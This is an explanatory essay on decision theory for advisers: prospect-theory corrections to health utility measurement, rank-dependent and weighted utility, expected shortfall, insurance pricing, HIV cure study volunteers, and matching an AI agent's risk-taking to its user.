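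The case for the correction is stronger when the patient faces a decision they haven't already been asked about. Suppose one drug gives a 0.95 chance of living with the illness and a 0.05 chance of death, while the operation now gives a 0.75 chance of full health. The drug's expected utility is about 0.86 with the uncorrected utility and 0.62 with the corrected one, compared with 0.75 for the operation. Neither option guarantees that the patient will stay as they are, so a dread of giving up something certain is a poor reason to prefer the drug. If that dread inflated the patient's first answer, the helper should not carry it over into this decision.

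### Testing the correction with five kinds of question

In the 2001 experiment, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker put both kinds of question to each participant and analysed the answers of 48 people. Their correction removed the gap between the two sets of utilities. They took the parameters from Tversky and Kahneman instead of fitting them to these answers, so the agreement did not come from tuning. But the result showed only that prospect theory could reconcile two particular methods.

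The 2007 study was a harder test. Sixty-five economics students at the University of Murcia attended five sessions, at least a week apart, each with a different kind of question. They valued two health states, A and B, over periods of 13, 24 and 38 years. The researchers dropped 2 students from the analysis of state A and 19 from the analysis of state B because they had not always preferred a longer life.

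Three of the methods compared a sure outcome with a gamble: probability equivalence, certainty equivalence and value equivalence. In value equivalence, students said how many healthy years the gamble would have to offer to be as good as a fixed number of years in the health state for certain.

In the remaining two methods, both options were risky. One option was a 0.35 chance of living in the health state, and otherwise death. In probability lottery equivalence, students said what chance of full health, with death otherwise, would be just as good. In value lottery equivalence, the chance of full health was also 0.35, and students said how many healthy years would make the two options equally good.

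The table shows the median answers for 24 years in state A, which involved some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain, and moderate anxiety or depression. The utilities in the last two columns are calculated from those medians, assuming every year of life counts equally. They may differ slightly from the medians of the students' individual utilities.

| Method | Median answer | Utility assuming expected utility | Utility corrected with the 1992 figures |
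|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence | 0.68 chance | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Certainty equivalence | 27 years | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Value equivalence | 28 years | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Probability lottery equivalence | 0.17 chance | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Value lottery equivalence | 11 years | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Under expected utility, the three methods with a sure outcome gave higher utilities than the two without one, and those three also disagreed with each other. The correction brought the three much closer together, and close to the value lottery result. But it moved the probability lottery result from 0.49, which fitted well with the value lottery, to 0.70, because the 1992 figures imply that people treat a 17 percent chance as 24 percent. The students seem to have distorted chances of that size much less.

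The researchers made 60 comparisons between pairs of methods, across both health states and all three periods. The differences were statistically significant in 44 comparisons under expected utility with equal value for every year, in 33 with the 1992 figures, and in only 15 when the researchers fitted prospect theory's parameters to the students' own answers. It isn't surprising that the fitted parameters did better, because the researchers chose them to make the methods agree.

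The fitted medians for loss aversion were between 1.53 and 2.13, lower than the 1992 figure, and the medians mostly showed less distortion of probabilities. For the patient who asked for a 0.90 chance, the medians for 24 years in state A give a corrected utility of about 0.74, instead of 0.65 with the 1992 figures. The helper would still recommend the operation with a 0.80 chance of success, but not one with a 0.70 chance, which the helper would recommend using the 1992 figures.

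The study is another reason not to apply the 1992 figures to everyone. The researchers compared how well four models fitted each student's answers, using the same parameters for the whole group. Prospect theory with the 1992 figures fitted best for only 2 to 16 percent of students, depending on the question, while prospect theory with the study's own medians fitted best for 41 to 81 percent. So prospect theory improved on expected utility for most students when its parameters came from similar people answering similar questions.

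One result fitted neither theory. The value-equivalence question reused each student's answer to the probability-equivalence question, so both theories implied that the student should ask for the original number of years, but students generally asked for more. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggested that people pay extra attention to whatever they have to state, whether a probability or a number of years. If so, correcting for loss aversion and probability weighting will not remove all of the bias.

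### Avoiding the correction by putting risk on both sides

Since the two lottery questions agreed under expected utility, a helper might use them and skip the correction. In an earlier version of the study, also called *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) mentioned this as a possible alternative and noted that McCord and de Neufville had found something similar for money in 1986. Skipping the correction would save a lot of work, because the helper would not need to measure the person's loss aversion or probability weighting.

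The researchers were more cautious in the published version. They declined to recommend the shortcut on the basis of their findings alone, because it had worked only because participants barely overweighted probabilities between 10 and 20 percent. Most earlier studies had found overweighting in that range. The agreement between the two lottery questions also depended on counting every year of life equally. When the researchers gave later years less weight, as most evidence suggests people do, the two questions produced significantly different utilities.

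Even so, a lottery question is a useful check on an individual's answer. The helper could ask the patient with the 0.90 answer what chance of full health would be as good as a 0.35 chance of living with the illness, with death otherwise in both cases. If the patient doesn't distort these chances, an answer near 0.32 supports the uncorrected utility of 0.90, and an answer near 0.23 supports the corrected utility of 0.65. Bleichrodt and colleagues also advise using several methods for one client and first checking whether the differences between the results affect the recommendation. If the operation has a 0.95 chance of success, the helper should recommend it whichever utility is right, so there is no need to settle the question.

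### The correction in health valuation

Health economists use utilities like these to compare treatments for whole populations. They multiply the years a treatment gives people by the utility of the health state those years are spent in, and call the result quality-adjusted life years. They can rarely discuss each answer with the person who gave it, so an automatic correction would be especially useful to them.

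Besides the standard gamble, researchers often use the time trade-off, which involves no gamble. People say how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, 10 years with an illness. If they say 7, the illness gets a utility of 0.7. Standard gambles tend to give higher utilities. *Behavioral Theories That Have Influenced the Way Health State Preferences Are Elicited*, a 2022 review, says that prospect theory entered the field through attempts to explain this difference.

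Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tested a correction for both methods on 99 students in Rotterdam. They used separate questions to measure each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and attitude to extra years of life, without assuming a particular formula for the curves. For the standard gamble, they used the equation from the 2001 proposal with each student's own numbers. Before the correction, the two methods gave significantly different utilities for all three health states, and afterwards they did not.

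This is better evidence than a model fitted to make the methods agree, because the parameters came from other questions. But correcting utilities with noisy individual measurements makes them noisier, and noise can hide a real difference. Agreement also doesn't show that the corrected utilities are accurate, since two methods can share an error. Lipman and his co-authors called for further validation. For a helper, the most relevant test would be whether corrected utilities better predict which treatments people choose, or which choices they still endorse later.

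In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) interviewed 150 members of the general public, rather than students, about six health states. They used a version of the time trade-off that also covers states people consider worse than death. The correction lowered the utilities, mainly because of loss aversion. Lower utilities for illness make cures look more valuable and treatments that only prolong life with the illness look less valuable, so a health service that adopted the correction might fund different treatments. The researchers left open whether and how to use the correction in practice.

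Health economists have mostly not adopted this correction. According to *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, a 2025 paper on valuing children's health, nearly all applications of the time trade-off still assume that every year counts equally and make no correction. This approach is simple and applies the same rule to everyone, but it also assumes that loss aversion is zero.

### How far to trust the numbers

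The correction can be no better than prospect theory's account of how people answer questions about risk, and researchers still disagree about how good that account is. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout compared several theories on laboratory choices and concluded that the 1992 version of prospect theory needs to do "a much better job of explaining the data".

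Loss aversion may depend on the setting. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, identified six features of experiments that make people more likely to behave as loss aversion predicts. One is presenting the safe option as the status quo. A probability-equivalence question about a patient's current illness does this, so correcting for loss aversion is reasonable there. It is less clear that the same person needs an equally large correction when neither option is the status quo.

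Some critics argue that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that the critics define loss aversion in a way that mixes it with probability weighting and with people's declining sensitivity to larger gains and losses. When they measured loss aversion separately from these, they found that it did not depend on stake size.

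Research on the small bets in Rabin's theorem also supports this. In *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts by Peter P. Wakker*, Wakker summarises an experiment that he and several colleagues designed to find out why people refuse such bets. They attributed the refusals entirely to the reference point and found no contribution from the curve of the utility function or from probability weighting. So if a client refuses a small bet, a helper has good reason to suspect loss aversion before concluding that the client has little use for more money.

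### Prospect theory as the criterion

If prospect theory describes the patient's attitude to risk so well, why not use it to rank the options too? The advice would then match the answer of the patient who asked for a 0.90 chance, so the helper would not have to overrule them.

The trouble is that this advice depends on the reference point, which the helper's wording can move. Suppose the illness really does have a utility of 0.65 for the patient, and the operation has a 0.88 chance of full health, otherwise death. With the 1992 figures, prospect theory gives these results:

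| Reference point | Value of living with the illness | Value of the operation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's present health | 0 | −0.04 | Decline |
| Death | 0.65 | 0.69 | Operate |
| Full health | −0.79 | −0.43 | Operate |

The values in each row are measured from that row's reference point, so they can be compared only within a row. A surgeon who talks about what the patient could lose encourages the comparison in the first row. Describing both options as ways of staying alive encourages the second, and talking about getting back to normal encourages the third. The chances and outcomes are the same in all three. Under expected utility, the operation is the better choice however the surgeon describes it, because 0.88 is more than 0.65.

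Tversky and Kahneman list framing effects among the facts that a descriptive theory has to explain. These effects violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same preferences. A theory that predicts the effects of rewording is useful to a helper who wants to know whether a patient will accept an operation. But if the helper also used the theory to decide what to recommend, rewording the problem could change which advice counted as best, and a helper who profits from the operation would have a reason to reword it. Even an honest helper has to choose some wording, and that choice could change the recommendation.

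The strongest reply is that a person's present situation is a fact about their life, not an accident of wording. Losing a home may be worse for someone than never having had it, because they have built their plans and friendships around it. In 1994 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the decision analyst Detlof von Winterfeldt defended a prescriptive approach that makes the status quo central and divides decisions into gains and losses. They still insisted on the basic axioms of rational preference, but made an exception for this way of structuring a problem because it comes so naturally to people.

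Enrico De Giorgi and Thorsten Hens made a more practical case for using prospect theory in wealth management. They argued that it matches how investors see risk, that a suitable version of it is consistent with rational choice, and that advisers can explain it to clients with a simple diagram of reward against risk. Using data on private clients, they reported considerable monetary gains from replacing mean-variance analysis, which judges a portfolio by its average return and how much the return varies. But mean-variance analysis counts an unexpectedly good year as a risk, just like a bad one, so prospect theory could beat it without being better than expected utility. The size of the gain also depends on how the portfolio is valued. A portfolio chosen to maximize value under prospect theory will score well by that standard, but this will persuade only clients who already accept the standard.

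These defences work best when the client chooses the reference point, has a reason for it, and would keep it if the adviser described the options differently. For example, a retired client may need $40,000 a year to stay in their home and care far more about falling $5,000 short than about having $5,000 extra. The adviser should take that into account, but can do so without using prospect theory as the criterion. If the reference point stays fixed and the weights equal the probabilities, prospect theory's formula is expected utility with a utility function that is steeper below $40,000.

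Prospect theory would then differ from expected utility as a guide to the client's choices in only two ways. Its reference point moves, either with the wording of a choice or with each win or loss in a series of bets. It also weights probabilities, so a client would pay for protection against a 1 percent risk of loss as though the risk were about 4 percent. Even a client with a good reason to guard against the worst outcome might not want every small risk magnified this way.

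## Ranking options by rank-dependent utility

Rank-dependent utility may suit a client who wants to guard against the worst outcome. The helper can give a small chance of disaster more weight than its probability and a small chance of a windfall less, whereas prospect theory's usual weights magnify both. The model also has no reference point, so the helper ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best in the same order whether a surgeon describes them as gains or losses.

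### The formula

Call an option's possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ, from worst to best. The value of the option is

u(x₁) + w(chance of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(chance of at least xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Rank-dependent utility starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to get at least that. It then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by w(p), where p is the probability of getting the better outcome or one at least as good. The function w never decreases as p rises, and w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p for every p, the result is expected utility.

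Suppose someone who values every dollar equally is offered a coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. The worst result is −$100, and there is a 0.5 chance of getting $300 more than that. The expected utility is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, so the person should accept. But if w(p) = p², the 0.5 chance gets a weight of 0.25, so the value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 and they should decline.

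Someone who squares the probability of reaching each level values a gamble as if they had to play it twice and keep the worse result, because the chance that two independent draws both reach a level is the square of the chance that one does. A helper can describe the rule to a client this way and ask whether it is more cautious than they want.

It matters that w applies to the chance of getting a given outcome or better. Suppose a helper instead squared the probability of each outcome separately. An even chance of $100 or $110 would score 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 110 = 52.5, so the helper would recommend a sure $100 over a gamble that can't pay less than $100. Weights that magnify small probabilities cause the opposite error. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 figures for gains, a 10 percent chance counts as about 19 percent. A gamble with ten equally likely prizes from $90 to $99 would then be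 worth about $176, and the helper would recommend it over a sure $100.

Both recommendations violate dominance, and rank-dependent utility rules them out. If one option offers at least as good a chance as another of reaching each level, each of its steps gets at least as much weight, so its total can't be lower. The even chance of $100 or $110 scores 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 102.5. In their 1979 theory, Kahneman and Tversky transformed each probability separately, so they had to add a preliminary step in which people discard dominated options. In 1992 they adopted Quiggin's method instead.

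### Allais's problems with squared probabilities

Let the utility of a prize be the square root of its size in millions, so that $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of about 2.236. Option B pays nothing at worst, with a 99 percent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. If w(p) = p², its score is

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2.236 − 1) = 0.980 + 0.012 = 0.992.

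| Option | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million | 1.114 | 0.992 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.224 | 0.022 |

The person should choose A and D with squared probabilities, but B and D with expected utility and the same utilities for money. The choice in the second problem is the same because both options there have a small chance of winning, and squaring shrinks those chances by similar proportions. In the first problem, A is certain, so squaring lowers only B's value.

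Squaring makes the 1 percent chance of nothing in B count as about 2 percent. It also makes the 10 percent chance of $5 million count as only 1 percent, which accounts for most of the drop from 1.114 to 0.992. So a helper who tells a client that this criterion "protects you from the worst case" leaves out the larger effect, which is that the best outcome gets less weight.

The result also depends on how much the person values money. Squaring the probabilities produces the Allais choices if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the person as $1 million. If $5 million is worth five times as much, B scores 1.02 and ranks above A.

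Rank-dependent utility also avoids the problem in Rabin's theorem, where a person who turns down a small bet must also turn down far better ones. Someone who squares probabilities and values every dollar equally will refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, which scores −47.5, but will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning anything over $3,000. This doesn't prove that people refuse small bets for rank-dependent reasons, since the experiment that Wakker summarises traced the refusals to the reference point.

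### Yaari's version and Buchak's defence

Quiggin originally called his model "anticipated utility". He wanted to explain the Allais choices and why many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. He proposed that people overweight unlikely outcomes only when those outcomes are extreme.

In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari proposed a version in which utility equals money, so w must represent all of a person's caution. He called it the dual theory because it transforms probabilities instead of money, the reverse of expected utility. Yaari's version fits someone who values each dollar as much as the last but hates to gamble, and the helper has to measure only one function.

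But it can lead to extreme advice. Suppose a client can divide their savings between cash and a share that is equally likely to gain 70 percent or lose 20 percent. With squared probabilities, each dollar in the share is worth 2.5 cents more than a dollar in cash (−0.20 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.025), so the client should put everything into the share. If the possible gain were 50 percent, each dollar in the share would be worth 2.5 cents less than a dollar in cash, and the client should hold only cash. Because every dollar counts the same, a mixture never ranks above both extremes. Square-root utility would fix this. A client who combined it with squared probabilities would put about 37 percent of their savings into the share with the 70 percent gain.

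Neither Quiggin's model nor Yaari's explains why a sensible person would want to transform probabilities they know to be correct. Lara Buchak argues that a person who knows how much they want each outcome, and how likely it is, still has to decide how much the worse possibilities should matter compared with the better ones. They can average by probability, but she sees no reason why everyone must. In Buchak (2016), *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, she compares this decision to dividing goods fairly among one's "future possible selves", some of whom will be luckier than others.

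On this view, caution is different from pessimism. A pessimist thinks the bad outcome is more likely than it is, and a helper should correct that mistake. Buchak's cautious person agrees that the chance of $5 million is 10 percent, but doesn't want such an unlikely benefit to count for much. Buchak still requires a person to prefer a better chance of a good outcome to a worse one, and accepts that some attitudes to risk may be too extreme to be reasonable.

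She also keeps a restricted form of the sure-thing principle, which applies only when the tickets have the same order from worst to best in every option. Allais's problems don't meet this condition, because ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 in B but more in C. Replacing the common million with nothing therefore changes which tickets are bad, so someone who cares about the bad tickets has a reason to change their choice.

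A helper who adopts this criterion has to be careful about how the utilities are measured. Suppose a client thinks an even chance of $100 is worth $25. Under expected utility, that answer fits square-root utility. Under rank-dependent utility with squared probabilities, it fits a client who values every dollar equally. A helper who used square-root utility and squared the probabilities would count the client's caution twice and value the gamble at $6.25. They might then advise selling it for $7, even though the client thinks it is worth $25. For the same reason, Buchak warns against using the standard gamble to measure utilities for her theory.

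### Objections to the theory

Paul Samuelson and John Broome worried that people who reject the sure-thing principle evaluate outcomes inconsistently. With squared probabilities, winning nothing on ticket 1 has a weight of about 2 percent in option B. In option D, where 90 tickets pay nothing, the average weight per losing ticket is only 1.1 percent. Why should the same bad ticket count for more in one gamble than in the other? Buchak can answer that winning nothing has the same utility in both gambles, and only its place among the other outcomes has changed. This is a fair answer for someone who judges gambles as wholes, but it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Savage that tickets should be judged one at a time.

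Some philosophers reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility by describing the outcomes in more detail. Buchak's theory can account for those choices without the extra detail, but some other choices still require it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, takes an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. In rank-dependent utility, a gamble can never score higher than its best outcome, so no choice of w can explain her preference. The helper has to include fairness in the description of the outcomes, as they would under expected utility.

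A more practical objection concerns repeated bets. The textbook gives the example of someone who can pay £0.40 for an even chance of £1. The bet gains £0.10 on average, and someone who buys it repeatedly can be confident of making money overall. With squared probabilities and utility equal to money, each single bet is worth −£0.15, so the person would turn it down every time. But they would value a package of 100 such bets at about £7. If the helper applies the criterion to each bet separately, the client will miss out on a package they want.

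Buchak accepts the point about repetition and uses it to explain why even people who like risk shouldn't keep buying lottery tickets, since their results will approach the average, which is a loss. So the helper should evaluate a series of gambles as a whole. Average payoffs can still be a poor guide in the long run. The textbook describes a start-up with a 20 percent chance of paying back ten times the investment. Its average return is excellent, but anyone who puts all their money into ten such ventures in a row will almost certainly go broke.

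The same difficulty arises when the person takes only one bet but faces other risks. Suppose a client's income next year is equally likely to be anything from $20,000 to $120,000, and a friend offers the coin toss for $200 or −$100. On its own, with squared probabilities, the toss was worth −$25. Added to the client's uncertain income, it is worth almost exactly the $50 it is worth under expected utility. The toss no longer determines whether the client has a good or bad year, so its gains and losses get nearly the same weight.

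In 2017 the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued that Buchak's theory has trouble even with the Allais choices once the outcomes include everything else that might happen to the person. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Buchak acknowledges that, strictly speaking, a monetary outcome should describe the person's total fortune. If a helper follows that rule, rank-dependent utility and expected utility lead to much the same advice about small, independent risks, but they can still disagree about risks large enough to decide how the person's life goes.

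The encyclopedia entry also lists the worries that people who reject the independence axiom may turn down free information or reverse their own plans as events unfold.

### Expected shortfall in banking

Financial regulators already use a rule of this kind. In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, published new rules on the risk of trading losses. Banks that use their own models have to calculate expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. Mathematically, this is rank-dependent utility with utility equal to money and a function w that is 0 for probabilities up to 97.5 percent and then rises in a straight line to 1.

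Expected shortfall replaced value at risk, which reports only the loss at a cut-off point. Suppose a bond has a 2 percent chance of losing $100. Its value at risk at the 97.5 percent level is zero because the chance of a loss is below 2.5 percent. If a bank holds two such bonds with independent risks, the chance of at least one loss is almost 4 percent, so the value at risk rises to $100 and diversifying looks dangerous. Expected shortfall is $80 for each bond alone and about $102 for the two together, which is less than the $160 sum and correctly shows a benefit from spreading the risk.

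For an individual, though, expected shortfall would be a bad criterion. In Allais's first problem, it values A at $1 million and B at $600,000. In the second, it values both C and D at zero, so a person using it would have no reason to prefer a chance of $5 million to a chance of $1 million. They would also refuse a gamble with a 97.5 percent chance of winning $1 million and a 2.5 percent chance of losing a dollar.

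Regulators can ignore the upside because they use the rule to set how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The bank still chooses its own investments and has good reason to consider profits. If it fails, depositors and taxpayers may suffer losses without having shared in those profits. So the Basel rules show that a large institution can calculate and check a rank-dependent measure and that it works as a limit on risk, but not that a person should rank their options by it. The committee also chose the 2.5 percent figure itself, whereas an adviser would have to find out what each client wants.

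### How much to pay for insurance

A helper can better compare expected utility and rank-dependent utility by applying them to insurance, because each implies a highest price worth paying. The literature review *Behavioral insurance and economic theory* describes the different theories as agreeing on the concept of a risk premium, the amount someone would give up on average to get rid of a risk. Rank-dependent utility only adds a second reason for wanting to get rid of the risk.

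The table shows the most a person with $400,000 should pay for full insurance against each of two losses, if that loss is the only risk they face.

| Loss | Average loss | Expected utility, square-root utility | Squared probabilities, utility equal to money | Squared probabilities, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television repair: 7% chance of $400 | $28 | $28 | $54 | $54 |
| House fire: 0.3% chance of $300,000 | $900 | $1,199 | $1,797 | $2,393 |

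If the fire policy costs $1,100, the person should buy it under any of these criteria. If it costs $1,500, the helper needs to know whether the person gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities. For the television, the curve of the utility function makes almost no difference, because losing $400 hardly changes the person's wealth.

The television figures come from real purchases. According to *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, one in four television buyers takes out an extended warranty, and on average these buyers are willing to pay $90 or more against a 7 percent chance of losing at most $400. That is too much even with squared probabilities. To justify $90 with utility equal to money, the buyer would have to raise probabilities to a power of about 3.5, and would then value an even chance of $100 at only $9. The helper can ask whether they would really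 sell it for that. If not, they may have overestimated how often televisions break. (A different curve, steep only near certainty, could also fit, so one such question isn't conclusive.)

The case for the warranty is even weaker if the buyer faces other risks. For a client who values every dollar equally and has the uncertain income from the coin-toss example, the squared-probability limit falls from $54 to about $28. The loss from a house fire is much larger than the usual variation in someone's income, so other risks don't weaken the case for fire insurance in the same way.

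Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, used this kind of calculation to judge people's actual decisions. In a laboratory, they estimated each participant's attitude to risk from one set of choices, allowing for rank-dependent optimism or pessimism. They then offered the same people insurance policies with known chances of loss. For each policy, they subtracted the premium from what the policy was worth to the participant, and checked whether the participant had bought the policies that would leave them better off.

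Many had not, and Harrison and Ng found that the number of people who bought insurance was a misleading guide to whether it had helped them. Yet researchers who test insurance in developing countries often measure success by sales. The designers of one rainfall insurance scheme calculated the premium with an elaborate formula, then sometimes lowered it because they believed farmers wouldn't pay that much. Harrison and Ng point out that if every purchase counted as proof of a benefit, nobody could ever find that insurance had made someone worse off.

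Ranking options by rank-dependent utility gives a helper grounds to advise someone against a purchase they are about to make, but the advice is only as good as the estimate of the person's attitude to risk. If people's attitudes to risk change from one task to another, a purchase that looks like a mistake might reflect an attitude that the task used for the estimate missed. The helper should therefore ask more questions before calling the purchase wrong.

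Very rare disasters cause the opposite problem. *The Behavioral Economics of Insurance* notes that people buy too little cover against them and, when the chance is low enough, ignore them altogether. Existing rank-dependent models can't describe this, because their weights for small probabilities don't drop to zero. This makes them a poor choice for predicting who will buy flood insurance. But for ranking a client's options, a model that gives some weight to a rare flood may be what the client needs.

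### Volunteers for HIV cure studies

Buchak applies her theory to people with HIV who volunteer for early studies of possible cures. Existing drugs control the virus, but some of these studies require volunteers to stop taking them. *Addressing the Conundrum of Risk/Benefit Assessment* (Henderson, Peay and colleagues, 2017) describes the early trials as having uncertain and potentially high risks, with minimal chance of clinical benefit. This raises the questions of why anyone would join and whether researchers should let them.

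A volunteer may want to help other patients or contribute to science, and those values belong in the utilities. Another may wrongly believe that a cure is likely, and the researcher should correct that belief before going further. Buchak describes a third kind of volunteer, who knows the odds but gives the best outcomes more weight than their probabilities. She calls such people risk-inclined. In her example, the best half of the possibilities might have a weight of 0.6 and the best tenth a weight of 0.2, which is close to raising each probability to the power of 0.7.

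Suppose a volunteer values an improvement at 10 units and a complication at −10. The scores below compare joining either of two imaginary studies with staying out, which scores zero.

| Study | Expected utility | Cautious volunteer (p²) | Risk-inclined volunteer (p^0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of improvement, 15% chance of a complication | −0.5 | −2.7 | +0.9 |
| 10% chance of improvement, 5% chance of a complication | +0.5 | −0.9 | +1.6 |

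If an ethics committee approved only studies with positive expected utility, it would keep the risk-inclined volunteer out of the more dangerous study. It would also approve the safer study, even though joining it is a bad choice for the cautious volunteer. Buchak therefore recommends that committees approve a study if some reasonable people would want to join, and that researchers then screen out volunteers who are too cautious for it.

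She does not think this puts freedom of choice ahead of the volunteer's interests. She argues that when neither option is better in every possible case, nobody can say which is in a person's interests without knowing how that person weighs risks. A doctor knows more about the chances of each outcome, but knowing the chances doesn't settle whether to take the gamble.

A researcher might object that hundreds of risk-inclined volunteers will almost certainly do worse on average than if they had all stayed out. Buchak replies that each volunteer has one life and gets one result, not the average. I see no arithmetical error in this reply, but it would not help an adviser who makes hundreds of small bets for a single client, because that client receives the total.

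The harder problem is distinguishing a volunteer's taste for risk from a misunderstanding, particularly for a researcher who needs to fill a study. Buchak suggests asking about gambles with health, since people may treat risks with money differently, and checking which framing of the outcomes the volunteer endorses. She admits that her proposal makes these checks more important. If they fail, a volunteer could be seriously harmed because the researcher was wrong about their attitude to risk.

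### Software that acts for a user

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask how much risk a computer program should take when it acts for a user with little supervision. They imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The new restaurant doesn't take reservations, and each has a 50 percent chance of getting in. Nate would try the new restaurant, but Kate would book the mediocre one.

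Suppose the better dinner is worth 10 to both of them, the other dinner is worth 4, and failing to get in is worth 0. Trying the new restaurant then has an expected utility of 5, but with Kate's squared probabilities it scores 2.5, which is less than the 4 for the other dinner. So a program given only their utilities and the odds would send Kate to the wrong restaurant. If the chance of getting in were 70 percent, the new restaurant would score 4.9 with squared probabilities, and the program could make the same choice for both.

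Whether the program should copy Kate's caution depends partly on why she is cautious. Clatterbuck and her co-authors imagine a financial adviser who secretly makes a wild bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client cares about risk only because it affects how much money they end up with, they have lost nothing. If they mind having their savings put at risk, the adviser has wronged them despite the profit. A program that represents its user, for example by arranging meetings in their name, has a stronger reason to copy their attitude to risk than one the user treats as a tool for getting a result.

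Clatterbuck and colleagues nevertheless advise developers against building a program on the assumption that rank-dependent utility, or any other formal theory of risk, correctly describes its user. Researchers don't agree on which theory describes people best, and the same person may fit different theories at different times. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest instead asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and matching them with one of several ready-made programs. A user who answers 0 or 1 might get a program that plans for them to reach the airport six hours before an international flight, while one who answers 9 or 10 might get a program that plans for an hour.

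A rating is easy to explain, but it doesn't tell the program what to do in a situation that nobody has labelled as safe or risky. A developer could use the rating to choose between a few weighting functions, such as p² for cautious users and p for neutral ones, and then show the user what each would mean in practice. The function would extend the user's answers to new cases, and needn't describe their psychology exactly.

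Buchak has argued that a helper who can't ask about a person's attitude to risk should use the most cautious one that is still reasonable. That default can be expensive. Clatterbuck and her co-authors reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab showing how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14 percent along the way, and an aggressive one about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44 percent. Someone saving for retirement might choose either after seeing these figures, so a helper should show them before assuming that the person wants to be careful.

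## Ranking options by weighted utility or disappointment aversion

In weighted utility, unlike rank-dependent utility, winning nothing has the same weight in every gamble. The History of Economic Thought Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* traces the idea to work by Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon in 1979. Chew's *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean* (1983) presents it as a new kind of average with two uses. One is finding the sure sum that a person considers as good as a gamble, which also resolves the Allais paradox. The other is finding the income that, if everyone received it, would be as good as a society's actual, unequal incomes.

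### The formula and Allais's problems

An option's score is

[p₁ × w(x₁) × u(x₁) + … + pₙ × w(xₙ) × u(xₙ)] / [p₁ × w(x₁) + … + pₙ × w(xₙ)],

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, u(x₁) is its utility and w(x₁) is its weight, which must be positive. If every outcome has the same weight, the score is the expected utility.

A helper can explain the formula with Allais's 100 tickets. Suppose winning nothing has a weight of 15 and every other outcome has a weight of 1. The helper replaces each losing ticket with 15 copies, then works out the expected utility of a draw from the larger pile. Option B has one losing ticket, so the pile grows to 114 tickets and the chance of winning nothing rises from 1 percent to about 13 percent.

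With utilities of 0, 1 and 2.236 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, B scores

(0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2.236) / (0.01 × 15 + 0.99) = 0.977,

so the sure million wins with a score of 1. In the second problem, D beats C by 0.016 to 0.008. Both have so many losing tickets that copying them divides both scores by about the same number.

A weight of 15 is enormous, though. If utility is the square root of money, as before, this person would sell an even chance of $1 million for about $3,900. The price would be $250,000 under expected utility with the same utilities, and $62,500 with squared probabilities. If the weight also applied to small bets, the person would sell an even chance of $100 for 39 cents.

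With these utilities, the weight on getting nothing has to be more than 12.4 to produce the Allais choices, or more than 6.2 if the helper also halves the weight on $5 million. A weight of 2 is enough only if $5 million is worth between 1.11 and 1.2 times as much to the person as $1 million. So a helper who infers a weight from someone's Allais choices should also ask what sure amount they would take instead of an even chance of $1 million, since many people who choose A would probably want far more than $3,900.

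The helper also has to make sure the weights don't fall too steeply as outcomes improve. Suppose nothing and $1 million each have a weight of 1, but $5 million has a weight of 0.1. An even chance of $1 million then scores 0.5 and an even chance of $5 million scores 0.2. The helper would advise the person to turn down the larger prize at the same odds, which can't happen with rank-dependent utility.

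### Letting a coin decide

Weighted utility satisfies betweenness, which requires that a mixture of two gambles rank between them, or equal to both if the person finds them equally good. In *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, Chew and Epstein (1989) treated the theories that satisfy betweenness and the rank-dependent theories as the two main families of alternatives to expected utility.

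The formula satisfies betweenness because a coin toss between two gambles scores a weighted average of their scores, which can't be higher than both or lower than both. If the gambles score N₁/D₁ and N₂/D₂, where N is the top line of the formula and D is the bottom line, the coin toss scores (N₁ + N₂) / (D₁ + D₂). This is the average of the two scores, weighted by D₁ and D₂.

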